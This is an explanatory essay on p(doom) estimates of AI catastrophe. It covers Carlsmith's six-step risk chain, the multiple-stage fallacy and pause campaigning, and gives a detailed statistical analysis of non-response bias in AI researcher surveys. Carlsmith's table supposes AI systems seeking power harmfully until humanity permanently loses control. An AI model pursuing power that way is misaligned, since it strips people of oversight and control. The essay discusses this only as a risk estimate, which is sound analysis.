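Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, used a similar structure in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and arrived at about 5%. He broke the danger into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can affordably build highly capable AI that plans and pursues goals | 65% |
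| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in harmful ways, causing over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

According to a comment on *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070 and covers only one type of AI catastrophe, so it should be lower than a figure for all causes and all time. It is also sensitive to small changes of opinion. Raising the two 40% steps to 80% would quadruple the total to about 21%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

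Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and concluded that his overall chance was around 2%. Trump won the nomination. Events with a 2% chance can happen, but this estimate overlooked that a candidate who has cleared four hurdles has shown strengths that will help with the fifth. People tend to forget this when they estimate the later steps. They are also reluctant to give any step a probability as high as 97%, and they leave out routes to the same outcome that skip some of the steps.

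The same technique can also produce a high estimate. Suppose survival requires researchers to solve alignment in time, the leading companies to use the solution, their rivals to use it too, the solution to keep working on much smarter systems, and nobody to misuse the result. Someone who gives each step a 60% chance will get an 8% chance of survival, and so a p(doom) of 92%. A person with vague, middling opinions about everything can therefore get 5% or 92%, depending on which outcome they break into steps.

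*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how imprecise the results are. Its author had earlier multiplied the probabilities of 11 claims to get 37.5%, then discounted that to 3.38%. The claims must average about 91% each to produce 37.5%, and at 80% each they would give less than 9%. Just over a year after the 3.38% estimate, the author's figure had risen to 17.42%, about five times as high, though both were given to two decimal places.

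A chain of probabilities like Carlsmith's is most useful for locating a disagreement. He and Soares can compare their estimates for each step and find that they differ mainly about, say, the difficulty of making AI safe. The final probability deserves much less trust. So does an overall impression that doom is nearly certain, because such an impression hides where the reasoning could fail.

### Campaigning at 5%

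A person doesn't need a high p(doom) to want a pause. Soares told Bateman that if a bridge had a 25% chance of collapsing, nobody would keep it open for its benefits. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025), he compares AI to a plane without landing gear whose engineers think they have an 80% chance of building it during the flight. Both examples use risks lower than his own estimate, so they can persuade people who think he exaggerates. Some supporters of a pause argue that no other industry could impose even a 1% chance of death on the whole public.

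The Harvard audience shows that people do reason this way. Before the talk, 43% of them put the risk below 40%, but 93% agreed that reducing it should be a global priority. At least 36% of the audience must therefore have held both views. (Making something a priority is a weaker demand than a pause.)

The comparisons with bridges and planes leave out the cost of waiting. Drivers can take another bridge, but a patient with an incurable disease may have no alternative to a cure that AI could discover. Suppose a one-year pause would lower the risk of extinction from 5% to 4%. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, it would save

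0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million expected lives

About 60 million people die each year from all causes. Even on the absurdly optimistic assumption that AI would prevent all of these deaths, delaying it by a year would be worth it if the pause lowered extinction risk enough to save more than 60 million expected lives. Lowering the risk by half a percentage point would save only 40 million, so the pause would not be worth it on that assumption. Giving any weight to future generations, or being more realistic about what AI can cure, favours the pause.

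This calculation depends on how much a pause would reduce the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and thinks a pause would halve it has a better reason to campaign than someone who puts it at 90% and thinks a pause would achieve nothing. A pause could even do harm if careful developers stopped and careless ones caught up, as Greenberg suggested to Meindertsma. Meindertsma agreed that a badly designed pause would do this, but argued that tracking chip sales would prevent it.

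High estimates matter more when the proposed measures are drastic. Soares told the podcast host in October that he could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres if they had a real chance of producing superintelligence. Few people would accept that to remove a small risk. Still, most activists who give alarming figures use ordinary methods, and *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between the movement's urgency and its openness to drastic measures. One exception is Elliot Callender, 22, who on 2 December 2026 was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. A hunger strike, like Soares's decision to stop saving for retirement, is good evidence that someone is sincere, but it isn't evidence that they are right about the risk.

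### How campaigners use the researcher surveys

Campaigners often cite researchers' estimates, which are harder to dismiss than their own. Soares told Bateman he thought 49% of the field saw a greater than 10% chance that AI "just kills us all". That is close to the result of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which 41% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave a chance of 10% or more. But respondents were estimating the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, many answered exactly 10%, and only 15% of the researchers contacted replied.

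His remark in the landing-gear interview that "even the optimists" give about 10% is less accurate. On the main extinction question, 53% of the researchers gave answers below 10%, and Yann LeCun, the best-known optimist, considers the risk smaller than that of an asteroid strike. He could fairly say that some people who build AI and hope it will go well give 10% or more.

PauseAI's *FAQ* asks readers whether they would board a plane if its engineers thought it had a 14% chance of crashing. The 14% matches the mean for extremely bad outcomes in the 2022 AI Impacts survey, and the mean for the same question fell to 9% in 2023. Just before the question, the *FAQ* also gives the median of 5%, which is the typical respondent's estimate. Most people wouldn't board at 5% either, so PauseAI could have made the same argument with the median.

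The same page cites the 2021 survey of 44 safety specialists, whose average estimate was about 30%, and cautions that people who expect disaster are more likely to enter that field. It says AI researchers in general may have the opposite bias, because they may have chosen their work expecting AI to be beneficial. Both biases are plausible, but the page gives no measurement of either, so they can't justify raising the researchers' 5% by any particular amount.

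### Critics of the companies who reject talk of extinction

Many people who distrust AI companies also distrust p(doom). *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that some AI ethics researchers objected that the signatories of the 2023 open letters were ignoring humanitarian and environmental harms that AI was already causing. Others accused prominent signatories of trying to shut out competitors, or noted that several of them ran AI companies and could have paused on their own. Scientific American reports a similar complaint about the AI Impacts survey, that attention to extinction distracts from discrimination, invasions of privacy and the treatment of workers.

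The charge of self-interest applies more to executives than to activists. PauseAI wants to stop AI companies' most valuable work, and it points out that Yudkowsky and others were warning about extinction in the early 2000s, when they had no AI products to sell. A company's motive for mentioning a risk also doesn't affect how large the risk is.

Concern about extinction may draw attention away from other concerns in some settings but not others. The researchers who gave a median estimate of 5% for an extinction-level outcome were also widely worried about misinformation and inequality, so one person can hold both concerns. Newspaper front pages and parliamentary timetables have less room, so the concerns can compete there.

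The two camps have begun to mix. At a march through London in February 2026, PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk while other speakers raised different harms, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*. Émile Torres, one of the most prominent critics of the AI safety movement, has called effective altruism, which provides much of the movement's funding, "sort of a cult". Torres has also appeared on Stop AI's podcast and worn its T-shirt.

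## How low participation limits the conclusions

AI Impacts got no answer from 85% of the researchers it reached in 2023, and nobody knows what they would have said. Yet campaigners and sceptics both quote AI researchers' estimates as if they described the whole profession. If the non-respondents are less worried than the people who answered, the published figures are too high. It is possible to calculate how large the error could be, and other evidence gives some idea of how large it probably is.

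### Response rates compared

| Survey | Reached | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 6,323 | 327 | 5% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | about 117 | 44 | 38% |
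| Safety leaders' summit, 2026 | unknown | 59 | unknown |

(Michael's poll had 480 respondents, but only 327 belonged to the population he was trying to reach.)

The teams calculate response rates differently. O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL report a rate of 7.6% for their survey, counting everyone who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts puts the same survey's rate at 4%, counting only the responses used in the analysis. For its own survey, AI Impacts counts anyone who answered at least one question and excludes 1,607 addresses that didn't work. If we count only people who finished, the rates are 14% for AI Impacts in 2023 and 5% for the UCL team. The AI Impacts rate is still much higher, probably in part because it paid participants $50 and the UCL team paid nothing.

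AI Impacts has also published its delayed 2024 survey. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts mentions elsewhere that it contacted tens of thousands of people in 2024. If that means at least 20,000, the response rate was 8% or lower.

Grace and colleagues argue that their 15% response rate is within the normal range. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. A critic who commented on AI Impacts' summary of the results pointed out that leading medical journals ask for at least 60%. A rate that is normal for a large email survey can still be too low to establish what most of the profession thinks.

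### Why a large sample doesn't solve the problem

A survey can be wrong by chance, because the people who happened to answer were slightly unusual. For a share s among n randomly chosen people, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / n)

On the any-cause question, 47% of 1,321 respondents gave an extinction-level outcome a chance of at least 10%, so the margin is

1.96 × √(0.47 × 0.53 / 1,321) ≈ 2.7 percentage points

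Surveying four times as many people would halve it.

Non-response bias doesn't shrink in this way. If a proportion p of the people contacted reply, and the share is s among those who reply and t among those who don't, then

bias = (1 − p) × (s − t)

The number of people surveyed doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose only 27% of the researchers who didn't respond would have given 10% or more. The bias would then be 0.85 × 20, or 17 percentage points, and the true share would be 30%. With ten times as many invitations and the same response rate, the margin of error would fall below one point, but the survey's estimate would still be 17 points too high.

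The formula also shows that a low response rate doesn't cause bias by itself. If people ignore the invitation for reasons unrelated to their opinion of AI, s equals t and the bias is zero, even at a response rate of 4%. A lower rate increases the bias only when respondents and non-respondents hold different opinions.

### The widest possible range

Without any assumption about the people who didn't reply, the most anyone can do is work out the two extremes. If 47% of the 15% who answered gave at least 10%, they make up 7% of everyone contacted:

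0.15 × 0.47 ≈ 7%

If none of the others would have given an answer that high, 7% is the true share. If all of them would have, it is

7% + 85% = 92%

The true share could therefore be anywhere from 7% to 92%. Even with the medical journals' 60% response rate, it could be anywhere from 28% to 68%.

The median is even less constrained. If fewer than half of a group reply, its median could be above or below any given figure, depending on how the rest would have answered. No survey in the table is known to have reached a 50% response rate, so none of them can establish its group's median without some assumption about the people who didn't reply.

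Across the three versions of the extinction question, roughly 1,200 researchers gave at least 10%. Even if everyone who didn't answer would have given less, the survey would still be evidence against the claim that nobody in AI is worried.

The same caution applies to the survey Sandle reported in November 2026, in which more than half of the AI researchers who responded wanted to slow or stop frontier development. The response rate was 15%, so a bare majority of respondents would be only about 8% of the people contacted.

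### How much keener would worried researchers have to be?

The two extremes are very unlikely, because they require thousands of silent researchers to agree with one another. A more useful approach is to suppose that people who are worried about AI are r times as likely to answer as people who aren't. If the true share of worried people is q, the share among respondents is

s = rq / (rq + 1 − q)

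Solving for q gives

q = s / (s + r(1 − s))

The commenters on AI Impacts' summary discussed a case in which about 40% of respondents are worried and worried people are three times as likely to answer. The true share would then be

0.40 / (0.40 + 3 × 0.60) ≈ 18%

Suppose a survey invites 1,000 researchers, of whom 182 are worried and 818 are not. If 33% of the worried researchers and 11% of the others reply, the survey receives 60 worried answers and 90 unworried ones. The response rate is 15%, and 40% of the respondents are worried, compared with 18% of the researchers invited.

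Applying the formula to the actual results gives these true shares:

| Value of r | At least 5% for extremely bad outcomes | At least 10% for an extinction-level outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 67% | 57% |
| 1 (no bias, as published) | 58% | 47% |
| 1.5 | 48% | 37% |
| 2 | 41% | 31% |
| 3 | 32% | 23% |

The 5% median holds only if the middle column is at least 50%. That column falls to 50% when r is 0.58 / 0.42, or about 1.4. So if people who would answer 5% or more were just over 1.4 times as likely to take part as everyone else, the true median for extremely bad outcomes would be below 5%, perhaps 2% or 3%.

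An opposite bias would have just as large an effect. On the any-cause question, the true median would be 10% if people who would give at least 10% were 0.89 times as likely to respond to the survey as the rest (0.47 / 0.53).

One commenter who defended the survey thought that a threefold difference was implausibly large. The biggest differences he could find between groups, such as academics and people in industry, were about 1.5-fold, so he guessed that a published 40% might really be 30% or 50%. That seems a reasonable guess. If it's right, the finding that a sizeable minority of AI researchers see a risk of at least 10% still holds, but the 5% median could be off, because a 1.4-fold difference would be enough to change it.

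Larger differences do occur. In the forecasting panel run by Murphy and colleagues, the 14% of invitees with ties to effective altruism supplied 28% of the respondents, so they were more than twice as likely to take part:

(0.28 / 0.14) / (0.72 / 0.86) ≈ 2.4

That panel asked people to spend a year forecasting AI, which would attract enthusiasts far more strongly than a 16-minute survey would. People with such ties are also probably a small share of machine learning researchers. If they made up 3% of the field, all put the risk at 5% or more, and were 2.4 times as likely to respond, correcting for them would lower the share of respondents giving at least 5% only from 58% to 56%. The bias would change the result substantially only if mildly worried researchers without such ties were also more likely to respond.

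### What the critics object to

Some researchers object to the questions more than to the response rate. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part after reading the questions, and told Scientific American that many of them take "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen.

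Dietterich particularly disliked having to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything. His objection applies to the five-way question about the effects of HLMI, but the three questions about extinction-level outcomes don't require that assumption. Their medians were at least as high, so the assumption can't explain the 5% median.

If many researchers who think the risk is exaggerated refuse to take part for the same reason he did, the survey loses sceptics and its risk estimates will be too high. Van Erven's regret doesn't bias the results this way, because his answers presumably still count.

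Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't reply to strangers who want her to do more work. She suspects such surveys attract junior people and those keen to be heard. She also complains that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics, FAccT and AIES. Researchers who published only there could not have answered, which is a separate problem from non-response. Leaving them out would affect the results only if they hold different views and are numerous enough to matter among some 20,000 authors.

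Other critics question the survey's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Scientific American reports that some researchers think the influence of effective altruism shaped the survey's questions. Katja Grace replies that she has written one of the best pieces arguing against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' opinions vary more than people think. AI Impacts adds that funding for this work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias.

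These arguments are about motives, which outsiders can't check. It is more reassuring that Grace and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance and published the anonymised data, which Adamczewski used to recalculate the timelines. These steps make the results hard to tamper with, but a team with different interests might still choose very different questions, as the UCL team did.

### What AI Impacts' evidence rules out

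The invitation emails didn't mention risk, so views on extinction could hardly have affected whether people who had never heard of the survey took part. But the emails named some of the organisers and linked to earlier, well-publicised surveys, so people who knew of these could have guessed that the survey would ask about risk.

AI Impacts has some evidence that recognizing the organization behind the survey made little difference. In 2022 Grace sent invitations under various names and logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and every combination of logos drew a response rate of 8–9% before reminders. She says this wasn't a careful experiment. The 2016 survey is more convincing evidence, because few people had heard of AI Impacts then, yet the response rate was somewhat higher and the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was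 already 5%.

In the 2023 survey, 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Even if the 5% who left partway through were the least worried, the true median would be the answer now at the 47.5th percentile, which is the same as the reported median of 5%.

That calculation leaves out 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing. They could see the first three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. AI Impacts thinks many of them had probably left before reaching it, but some may have left because of it. If all 492 had answered the five-way question, the median would have stayed at 5% as long as at least 35 of them (7%) gave 5% or more. It's hard to believe that fewer than 35 would have done so, so dropout is not a serious threat to the 2023 figures.

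It is a serious threat to the 2022 figures, because only 73% of respondents finished that survey. The share giving extremely bad outcomes at least 10% was 48% of the 559 who answered, or about 268 people. If the other 179 of the 738 participants would all have given less, the share would have been

268 / 738 ≈ 36%

That is slightly below the 38% in 2023. So the apparent fall in concern between the two surveys could be entirely due to unworried people leaving the first one early, but only if all but about 12 of the 179 were unworried.

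Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. The proportion of women among respondents was 66% of the proportion among non-respondents, and for people in industry the figure was 61%. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, so Mitchell was right that the survey attracts junior people.

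None of these imbalances should change the results much. Industry and academia gave the same median, and highly cited researchers answered much like everyone else. Women did expect less extreme outcomes, but they are only about a tenth of the field. Suppose they should supply 10% of the answers and actually supply 7%, and that their average estimate is five points lower than men's. Giving them their proper weight would lower the overall mean by

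0.03 × 5 = 0.15 percentage points

People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of the risk, so correcting for the lower response rate there would raise the figures a little.

The comparison is weak evidence, though, because these traits barely predict what people think about extinction. The imbalances are therefore harmless. But two men of the same age at the same university can differ completely about AI, and only one of them may have answered, so even a perfect match on every trait would be little evidence about whether the respondents were unusually worried.

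The median answer was 5% among respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines, which is good evidence that AI safety enthusiasts aren't responsible for the headline figure.

The overall figures give a similar result. Suppose we remove the 10.3% of respondents who had thought a great deal about the subject, and assume that every one of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5%. Among those who remain, the share who did so is

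(0.58 − 0.103) / (1 − 0.103) ≈ 53%

The median is still 5%.

Neither result measures the views of sceptics who stayed away. AI Impacts tried to count them in 2024 by adding a link where people could explain why they weren't taking part. Only a handful used it, and in 2 of the 12 answers that AI Impacts reports, people said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from the research. AI Impacts thinks this tiny poll suggests that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions, but it doubts that the share is really that high. Even if it is, and those people would all give less than 5%, the share giving 5% or more falls only from 58% to 53%, as long as the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. If the proportion is one in six, as in the 12 answers, the share falls to about 50%, and the median might or might not fall below 5%. With only 12 answers, the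 true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 48%, even if those 12 were typical.

AI Impacts considers it implausible that non-response substantially affected its results. That is well supported if it means that campaigners don't dominate the responses. It is much less certain whether the typical AI researcher would say 5% or 2%, because a fairly small difference in willingness to answer would change that figure.

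The critic in the comments also doubted the survey because a computer science professor had told them its results didn't match the level of concern among colleagues. Grace asked why such impressions would be less biased than the survey. Her question is a good one. People choose their friends, and colleagues who would put the risk of extinction at 10% on an anonymous form may not mention it over lunch, so a survey can still be the best evidence available despite its flaws.

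### Polls of whoever turned up

Many figures for p(doom) come from polls that anyone who saw them could answer. These polls have no response rate, because nobody knows how many people decided not to answer.

In one poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, 21 people chose the mildest outcome they would call doom. Twelve then gave a probability that AGI would cause a catastrophe with mass loss of life, and the median was 15%. The last three questions received between five and seven answers each. For one of these, on how high p(doom) must be before developing AGI becomes unacceptable, the median answer was 1%.

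Chance alone makes these medians very imprecise. Suppose the 12 people were a random sample of some larger group. Each has an even chance of being below that group's median, like 12 tosses of a coin. The group's median falls between the third-lowest and third-highest answers unless two or fewer of the 12 are on one side of it. There are 1 + 12 + 66 = 79 ways for that to happen on each side, out of 2^12 = 4,096, so the probability that the interval contains the median is

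1 − 2 × 79 / 4,096 ≈ 96%

A 96% interval therefore leaves out only the two lowest and two highest of the 12 answers. With five answers, even the full range misses the median about 6% of the time.

Those calculations are also too generous, because the 12 people weren't a random sample. They chose to answer a post about doom on a forum where AI risk is a popular topic, and a few probably came from LessWrong after the organiser posted a link there. We therefore can't use the poll to work out the typical estimate, even among the forum's readers.

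Even a few people who disagree are enough for the survey to show that people use the word "doom" differently. About 17 of the 21 respondents didn't count disempowerment as doom, and about four did. But even if they had been a random sample, the share of the wider group who don't count it could be anywhere from 58% to 95%.

Kestin and Soares's poll at Harvard in March 2026 had a much higher participation rate. Of about 180 people in the room, 129 (72%) answered before the talk, and the 89 who answered both before and after had an average estimate of 50.5% beforehand. Most of the selection happened earlier, when people chose to attend an evening talk about extinction. Although the event was at Harvard, only 8 of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers, and 13 were retired.

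The 93% who already wanted reducing the risk to be a global priority give an idea of how unusual the audience was. In a national poll with the same wording in July 2023, 70% of US voters agreed. If the audience had come from a population like those voters, people who agreed would have been nearly six times as likely to be in the room:

(0.93 / 0.07) / (0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 5.7

Opinion may have changed between 2023 and 2026, which would reduce this number. But only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates asked in 2024 agreed, and comparing with them instead would raise it to about 20. Either figure is far larger than any difference that seems likely in the AI Impacts survey, so the 50.5% is very weak evidence about people outside that room.

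The poll is better suited to measuring whether the event changed minds, because it compares each person's estimates before and after the talk. Of the 35 people who changed their estimate, 29 raised it. If rises and falls had been equally likely, this many rises would occur less than once in 10,000 times. But 40 people answered only before the talk, and an average fall of 14 points among them would cancel out the average rise of about six points among those who answered twice. A fall that large seems unlikely, but some of those 40 may have left because they found the talk unconvincing. The poll also had no comparison group that heard a different talk, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of social pressure.

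A higher response rate can't make up for inviting an unrepresentative group. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Of the 826 people whose invitations the organisers could track, 20% took part, a higher rate than AI Impacts had. Of the full panel of 272, 79% completed all three rounds. But the organisers wanted people with experience of identifying or reducing harms from AI, who may see more danger than the typical machine-learning researcher. Even if everyone invited had responded, the results would have represented people in that line of work rather than the field as a whole.

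### Designs that would do better

The critic in the comments proposed writing to a random 4,000 researchers and offering each $100 to respond. If 30% answered, this would cost $120,000, slightly less than the roughly $139,000 that AI Impacts spent on rewards in 2023. But the other 70% might all hold a given view or all reject it, so the possible share of the sample holding that view would still span 70 percentage points.

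A much smaller sample would be better if it let the organisers follow up with each person. Suppose they chose 400 researchers at random, offered $300 each, and persuaded 60% to answer. The 240 replies would cost $72,000. The margin of error would rise from under three points to about six, but non-response is a bigger problem than random error, and the range of results that the missing answers could produce would shrink from 85 points to 40.

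Money may not be enough to raise the response rate to 60%. Grace replied that she had offered $100 the year before and that, if anything, it had lowered the rate. The critic found that hard to believe, but well-paid researchers may not care much about either sum. Phone calls, personal messages from colleagues or a few minutes at a conference might work better.

Even a modest increase would be informative if the organisers assigned the higher payment at random. Suppose 15% of one group answer for the usual $50, and 47% of them give a risk of at least 10%. In another group, a much larger payment persuades 35% to answer, and 42% of them do so. The extra 20% are people who would normally have stayed silent, and the share among them is

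(0.35 × 42% − 0.15 × 47%) / (0.35 − 0.15) ≈ 38%

The result would suggest that reluctant people are less worried, and roughly by how much. It would not directly measure the views of the 65% who refused even the larger payment, but they would probably resemble the reluctant group more than the eager one. AI Impacts accepts that paying some people much more than $50 would help to measure the bias.

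An easier check, which needs no new invitations, is to compare people who answered the first email with those who needed several reminders, since the second group has more in common with people who never reply. Reminders roughly doubled the response rate in 2022, from 8–9% to 17%, so the two groups would be about the same size. If the late group gave clearly lower estimates, the published figures would probably be too high. If both groups gave the same answers, there would be less reason to suspect a large bias.

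Dietterich would still object if more people took part, because he thinks few respondents analyse the risks carefully before answering. He would rather fund research into each risk and benefit. He also complains that the questions are slanted. To test this, AI Impacts could ask its critics to write half of the questions, then assign each respondent one half at random. If the critics' wording also produced a median near 5%, it would be much harder to blame the result on the people who wrote the survey.
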